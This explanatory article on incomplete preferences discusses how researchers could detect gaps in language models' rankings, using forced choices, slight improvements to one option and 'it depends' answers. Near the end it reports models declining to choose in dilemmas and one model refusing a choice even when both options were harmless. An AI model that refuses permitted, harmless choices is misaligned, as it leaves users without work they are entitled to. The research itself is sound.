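*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that the set of utility functions is essentially unique. It is only "essentially" unique because some functions can be added to the set without changing the model's preferences. For example, if B beats a lottery when u(B) is 0.3 and when u(B) is 0.8, B also beats it at every value in between, so adding a function with u(B) = 0.5 has no effect.

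This model satisfies independence. Mixing two options with the same third one shrinks the difference between them by the same factor under both utility functions, so the pair keeps its ranking, or remains unranked if it had none.

### Gaps that come from beliefs

A model can also have gaps in its ranking because it has no single probability for a state. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that a chooser with a set of probabilities prefers one act to another only if the act has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. In the urn example, where a model puts the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7, the maxmin model preferred a known 40% chance of A to a bet on red. A model that follows Bewley's rule can't rank the two, because the bet is worse if the chance of red is 0.3 and better if it is 0.7.

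The two models also rank the coin flip between red and black differently. The maxmin model ranks the flip, which has a known 50% chance of A, above either bet. Bewley's rule ranks the flip above the known 40% chance but doesn't rank it against a bet on red.

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which Bewley's rule describes, from indecisiveness in tastes, which a set of utility functions describes. A researcher can test for each separately. If a model cannot rank two lotteries with known odds, the cause is its tastes, because the odds are not in doubt. If it clearly prefers A to C but cannot rank two bets whose only outcomes are A and C, the cause is its beliefs. A model may be indecisive in both ways, and *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a theory by Galaabaatar and Karni that covers this case with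 a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility function.

Other rules leave fewer options unranked. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Unanimity of two selves in decision making*, propose that a chooser prefers f to g when f has both the better worst case and the better best case. Suppose the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet on black then wins with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7, so its worst case and best case are both better than those of a bet on red. Bewley's rule leaves the two bets unranked, because red is the better bet if its chance is 0.6.

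### What a forced choice records

When the model whose two utility functions put u(B) at 0.3 and 0.8 is forced to choose, the measured utility depends on how it picks. If it always takes the sure option when it can't rank the two, it switches at 0.8. If it always takes the gamble in those cases, it switches at 0.3. If it averages its two utility functions, it switches sharply at 0.55 and looks exactly like a model with complete preferences.

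If the model picks at random when it cannot rank the options, bisection will end somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on luck. A fixed list gives a more stable answer that is just as misleading. Suppose the researcher offers chances of A from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The model takes B at 0.2 and 0.3, takes the gamble at 0.8 and 0.9, and takes each half the time from 0.4 to 0.7. The best-fitting noisy choice model has u(B) = 0.55 and k of about 8, neither of which looks unusual. But it predicts that the model takes the gamble 22% of the time at 0.4 and 78% at 0.7, when the true figure is 50% at both. A flat stretch like this is a sign of a gap in the model's ranking, but the researcher has to look at the choice rates at each step to notice it.

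Burone and Decancq (2026) argue in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* that incomplete preferences yield intervals instead of single numbers for people's well-being, and that turning these intervals into a complete ranking requires a substantive choice about how to fill the gaps. Reporting 0.55 for B is a choice of this kind.

Some measures of completeness can't detect when a model is unable to rank two options. Buchanan and Foster define their completeness index as the probability that a model's answer is one of the permitted letters, so the index measures whether the model follows the answer format. A model that couldn't rank any two portfolios would still score perfectly if it named one of those letters at random.

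*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a person might be undecided. They may have strong reasons on both sides, as when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, or no reason to care, as when asked whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced answer looks the same in both cases. In the paper's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference.

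### Improving one option slightly

Slightly improving one option can distinguish a gap from indifference. If a model is indifferent between x and y, and prefers x⁺ to x, then transitivity implies that it prefers x⁺ to y. So if the model has no preference between x and y, and still has none between x⁺ and y, it was not indifferent between x and y.

Suppose a model splits evenly between B and a 50% chance of A, and the researcher raises the chance to 65%. An indifferent model with k = 11 now takes the gamble 84% of the time. The model with the gap from 0.3 to 0.8 still takes it half the time, if it picks at random. Lowering the chance to 35% should make the indifferent model choose B 84% of the time, while the other model should keep splitting evenly.

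The improvement has to be large enough to detect despite the noise in the model's choices. With k = 11, if the chance rose from 50% to 52%, an indifferent model would choose the improved option only about 55% of the time, and a researcher could mistake that for a gap. Asking the model to choose directly between the 65% and 50% chances is also a useful check that it detects the improvement.

The same test applies to an earlier finding about GPT-4o. When it chose between $3,000 and a car, it took whichever came first, which Mazeika and colleagues interpreted as indifference. If they are right, GPT-4o should choose $4,000 over the car in both orders. If it still takes whichever comes first at $4,000 and at $6,000, it may have a preferential gap between the money and the car, or it may have a strong bias toward the first option. Asking it to choose between two sums of money would help to separate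 these explanations. If order matters only when the sums are within a few dollars of each other, position bias alone can't explain why order decides between the car and money over a range of thousands of dollars.

A model without a gap can look as if it has one for two reasons. The comparison may be hard, so that k is much lower for this pair than for others. The choices would then change gradually as the gamble improves, whereas a gap produces a flat stretch with firm choices on either side. The model may also switch between complete rankings. If u(B) is 0.3 in half of its conversations and 0.8 in the rest, its choice frequencies match those of a model that picks at random within the gap.

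A model could realistically switch between rankings. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many rankings each model effectively uses when it decides whom a runaway car should kill. The estimates ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for people. A researcher could ask several questions in one conversation to see whether the model sticks to one ranking. Sticking to one would be only weak evidence that the model has a single ranking, because it might be repeating its earlier choices to be consistent.

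The test cannot detect gaps in a model's ranking if the model fills them by a fixed rule, such as always taking the sure option. If B is the sure option, the model consistently chooses it before and after the improvement, as it would if it preferred B. Only a different format, such as one that lets the model decline to rank the options, could reveal the gap.

### Separating indifference, hedging and gaps in people

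Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment that separates three reasons for randomizing between bets. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students saw two shapes and could bet on which had the larger area to win 30 Canadian dollars. All the students wanted the money, so any gap in how they ranked the bets had to come from their beliefs.

Each round had three questions. In one, the student stated what known chance of winning was as good as a bet on the left shape, as a single number or a range. The computer then drew a known chance at random. The student got that chance if it was above the range and kept the bet if it was below. If it fell within the range, one of the two was chosen by a coin flip. Another question worked the same way for a bet on the right shape. In the remaining question, the student picked left, picked right, or set the odds of a random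 choice between them.

A student who maximizes subjective expected utility gives two single numbers that add up to 1, and has a reason to randomize only if both are 0.5. A maxmin chooser also gives two single numbers, but they may add up to less than 1. If a student gives a range instead of a single number, neither theory fits. A range doesn't by itself prove that the student's preferences are incomplete, because some other choosers with complete preferences like to hedge by mixing a bet with a known chance.

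Some ranges do rule out a liking for hedging. Suppose a student gives the range 45–55% for both bets. At a known chance of 55%, the student accepts a coin flip between the left bet and the known chance, even though the known chance alone was available. The same goes for the right bet. If both of these coin flips are at least as good as the known 55% chance, then anyone who likes hedging must also find an even mixture of the two flips at least as good. Half of that mixture is the 55% chance, and the other half is a coin flip between left and right, which wins 50% of the time. The mixture therefore wins 52.5% of the time, which is worse than 55% for anyone who wants the prize, so the student cannot like hedging.

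The contradiction comes from treating each accepted coin flip as at least as good as the known chance, which is valid only if the student can rank the two. A student who accepts the coin flip because neither option seems better has not contradicted themselves.

Students' answers fitted subjective expected utility in 53% of rounds. Students gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those, their answers did not fit any complete preferences that allow for hedging. Students randomized between left and right in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues attribute 32% of these choices to indifference, 38% to hedging and 30% to incomplete preferences. The 30% is a lower bound, because a student with incomplete preferences can give answers that happen to fit complete ones.

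Two of the comparisons show what makes ranking difficult. One used two squares, and the other used two rectangles with almost exactly the same areas as the squares. Students picked the larger shape about equally often (58% for squares and 55% for rectangles). But 50% named 0.5 for both squares, which indicates indifference, and only 18% did so for the rectangles. Ranges were more common for the rectangles (54%) than for the squares (32%). Squares can be compared by looking at one side of each, but comparing rectangles requires weighing two sides, and most choices between tasks also require weighing more than one feature.

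Bewley's rule described the ranges fairly well. If a student thinks the chance that the left shape is larger is between a and b, the ranges should be a to b for the left bet and 1−b to 1−a for the right bet, so the four end points should average 0.5. The average was between 0.49 and 0.51 in 51% of rounds with a range. The experiment wasn't designed to test Bewley's rule, and Halevy and colleagues present this result with caution.

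The mechanism could miss gaps in the ranking of a language model that is good at arithmetic. Reporting a range, with a coin flip at every point in it, gives the model a lower overall chance of winning than reporting the midpoint as a single number. With the midpoint, the model gets the known chance whenever that chance is above the midpoint and keeps the bet whenever it is below. A model that works this out will always report a single number, even if it can't rank the bet against the known chances.

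### Letting models answer "equal" or "it depends"

*Mind the Gap* asked 24 language models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in the abstract, and then to choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set those values against each other. In some versions the models had to pick a side, while in others they could also avoid ranking the options by answering that the two were equal or that it depended on the situation.

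The models used these extra answers in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. Allowing them in the abstract comparisons, while still forcing a choice in the dilemmas, made the two rankings of values much more similar for many models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The correlations probably rose because forced answers to weak or open comparisons had added noise to the abstract ranking. When the models could also decline to pick a side in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers were left to produce a meaningful ranking.

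The high rates of neutral answers show how much a forced choice can conceal, but they don't measure incompleteness. "Equal" expresses indifference, and "it depends" may only mean that the question leaves out something relevant, such as the case in which privacy is being weighed against truthfulness. Developers also train models to sound balanced on contested questions. A useful follow-up would be to improve one option slightly. If a model is indifferent between two tasks and prefers less work, it should stop calling them equal when one becomes a little shorter.

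A model also has to recognize that a comparison is unsettled before it can report this, and models are bad at recognizing it even when someone else's preferences are written out for them. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of preferences and asked questions that the lists didn't always settle. For example, a person's ranking of ten books doesn't determine whether they would rather have the first and tenth books or the second and third. In almost every case like this, all four models chose the bundle with the single best item, even when the other bundle had 20 items and the one they chose had only one item. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

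Writing code didn't help, because the models built the same assumption into their programs and always answered open questions about bundles incorrectly. Offering "not enough information" as an option helped in some tasks, but it also led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose it when the answer did follow from the list.

When the lists gave only some pairwise comparisons, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro often ranked items whose order the comparisons didn't settle. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open-weight 120B model made the opposite error, calling items incomparable when a chain of comparisons connected them. A model's statement that it can't rank two options is therefore no more reliable than its choice between them. These tasks concern other people's preferences, but a model that fills gaps in a user's ranking may well do the same with its own.

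### Whether rational agents need complete preferences

The usual argument for completeness is a money pump, like the one against cycles. Suppose the model that can't rank B against gambles with a 30% to 80% chance of A has a 60% chance of A. Someone offers B in exchange, and the model may accept because it has no preference between the two. The person then offers a 50% chance of A for B, and the model may accept again for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with a 50% chance of A instead of the 60% chance it prefers.

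This model's preferences permitted each trade but never required it, unlike those of a model with cyclic preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, a model that has given up the 60% chance for B refuses to trade B for the 50% chance. Thornley also points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that agents who violate its axioms, such as completeness, will lose out.

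*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* formalizes such a policy and proves that it protects agents with gaps in their preferences, including when they are uncertain about what will happen.

Defenders of money pumps object to policies that make an agent's present choice depend on its past. *Money-Pump Arguments* makes a general case against avoiding exploitation by being resolute, or sticking to a plan. Under Thornley's policy, whether the model trades B for a 50% chance of A depends on whether it once held a 60% chance of A, even though that option is gone and the two remaining options are the same either way.

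This objection is stronger against cyclic preferences than against gaps. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse a trade that it prefers to make. The model that keeps B doesn't, because it doesn't prefer the 50% chance to B. But the policy requires the agent to remember what it turned down. A language model that receives the two offers in separate conversations can't follow the policy and may lose 10 percentage points without detecting the loss.

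An agent can also protect itself by keeping what it has unless it prefers the alternative, as Bewley originally assumed. The model would then refuse B at the start. *Choices without preferences* argues that completeness is neither compelling as a norm nor psychologically plausible. It uses incomplete preferences to explain why people stick with the status quo and value things more once they own them. If a language model values a task more after being assigned it, this could be a reasonable way to handle a gap in its preferences.

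Completeness also affects what Allais's pairs show. According to Helzner, the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the usual answers without a violation of independence by allowing some options to be incomparable. In the version with tasks, the better option in both pairs depends on whether u(B) is above or below 0.91. Suppose a model's utilities for B run from 0.85 to 0.95. It can't rank the options in either pair, so it may take the safer option in one and the riskier option in the other. For instance, when it has no preference, it might avoid any chance of C if it can and otherwise go for the better prize. Neither choice then expresses a preference, so the two don't contradict each other. This explanation fails if the model's choices put u(B) firmly on one side of 0.91 in several formats.

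### Refusing any chance of an outcome

A model may also rank every option and still refuse to accept any chance of a particular outcome, however small. Suppose it always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of C and considers A and B only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, but they violate continuity, so no single number for B can represent them. A set of utility functions doesn't help either, because the theorems of Aumann and of Dubra and colleagues also assume continuity.

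It is much harder to show that a real model has such preferences. Suppose it keeps B when offered A with a 1-in-1,000 risk of C. If it maximizes expected utility, this means that

u(A) − u(B) < (1/1,000) × (u(A) − u(C))

The loss from A to C is more than 1,000 times as large as the gain from B to A. This may be because C is terrible or because A is barely better than B. If the model also refuses a 1-in-a-million risk of C, the ratio is over a million. Each refusal of a smaller risk raises the lower limit, but no finite set of questions can show that the ratio is infinite. If the model firmly accepted any risk above zero, that would show that the prohibition isn't absolute.

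Researchers also need to check whether a model distinguishes between very small probabilities. If it treats a 1-in-1,000 risk and a 1-in-a-million risk alike, its refusal of the smaller one adds no information. To test this, researchers can ask the model to choose between A with a 1-in-1,000 risk of C and A with a 1-in-a-million risk of C, and see whether it reliably picks the smaller risk.

Ordinary behavior can be more informative than extreme questions. Nearly every command that a coding agent runs carries some tiny risk of deleting a user's files, so an agent that gave absolute priority to minimizing this risk would almost never run anything. If an agent works normally but refuses a gamble with an explicit 1-in-a-million chance of deletion, it may be ignoring risks below some threshold in its everyday work, or it may object to gambling with files rather than to the risk itself. A researcher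 can distinguish these explanations by offering two options with small but different risks of deletion. An agent that only minimizes the risk will pick the lower one, while an agent that objects to such gambles will refuse both.

A model can also refuse to choose because it has no ranking of the options. Chawla and colleagues observed that language models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases, and sometimes write that they are picking at random. The researchers allow for this in their statistical model by assuming that some fraction of the answers are coin flips. This assumption fits the observed answer frequencies but treats every such answer as noise.

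Changing the options can help identify the cause of a refusal. If the model refuses because it can't rank the options, making one of them much better should produce an answer. If it refuses because one option is forbidden, improving that option won't produce an answer, but replacing it will. If it refuses because of the subject or the form of the question, it will still refuse when both options are harmless, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when the tokens it was deciding about had no further use.
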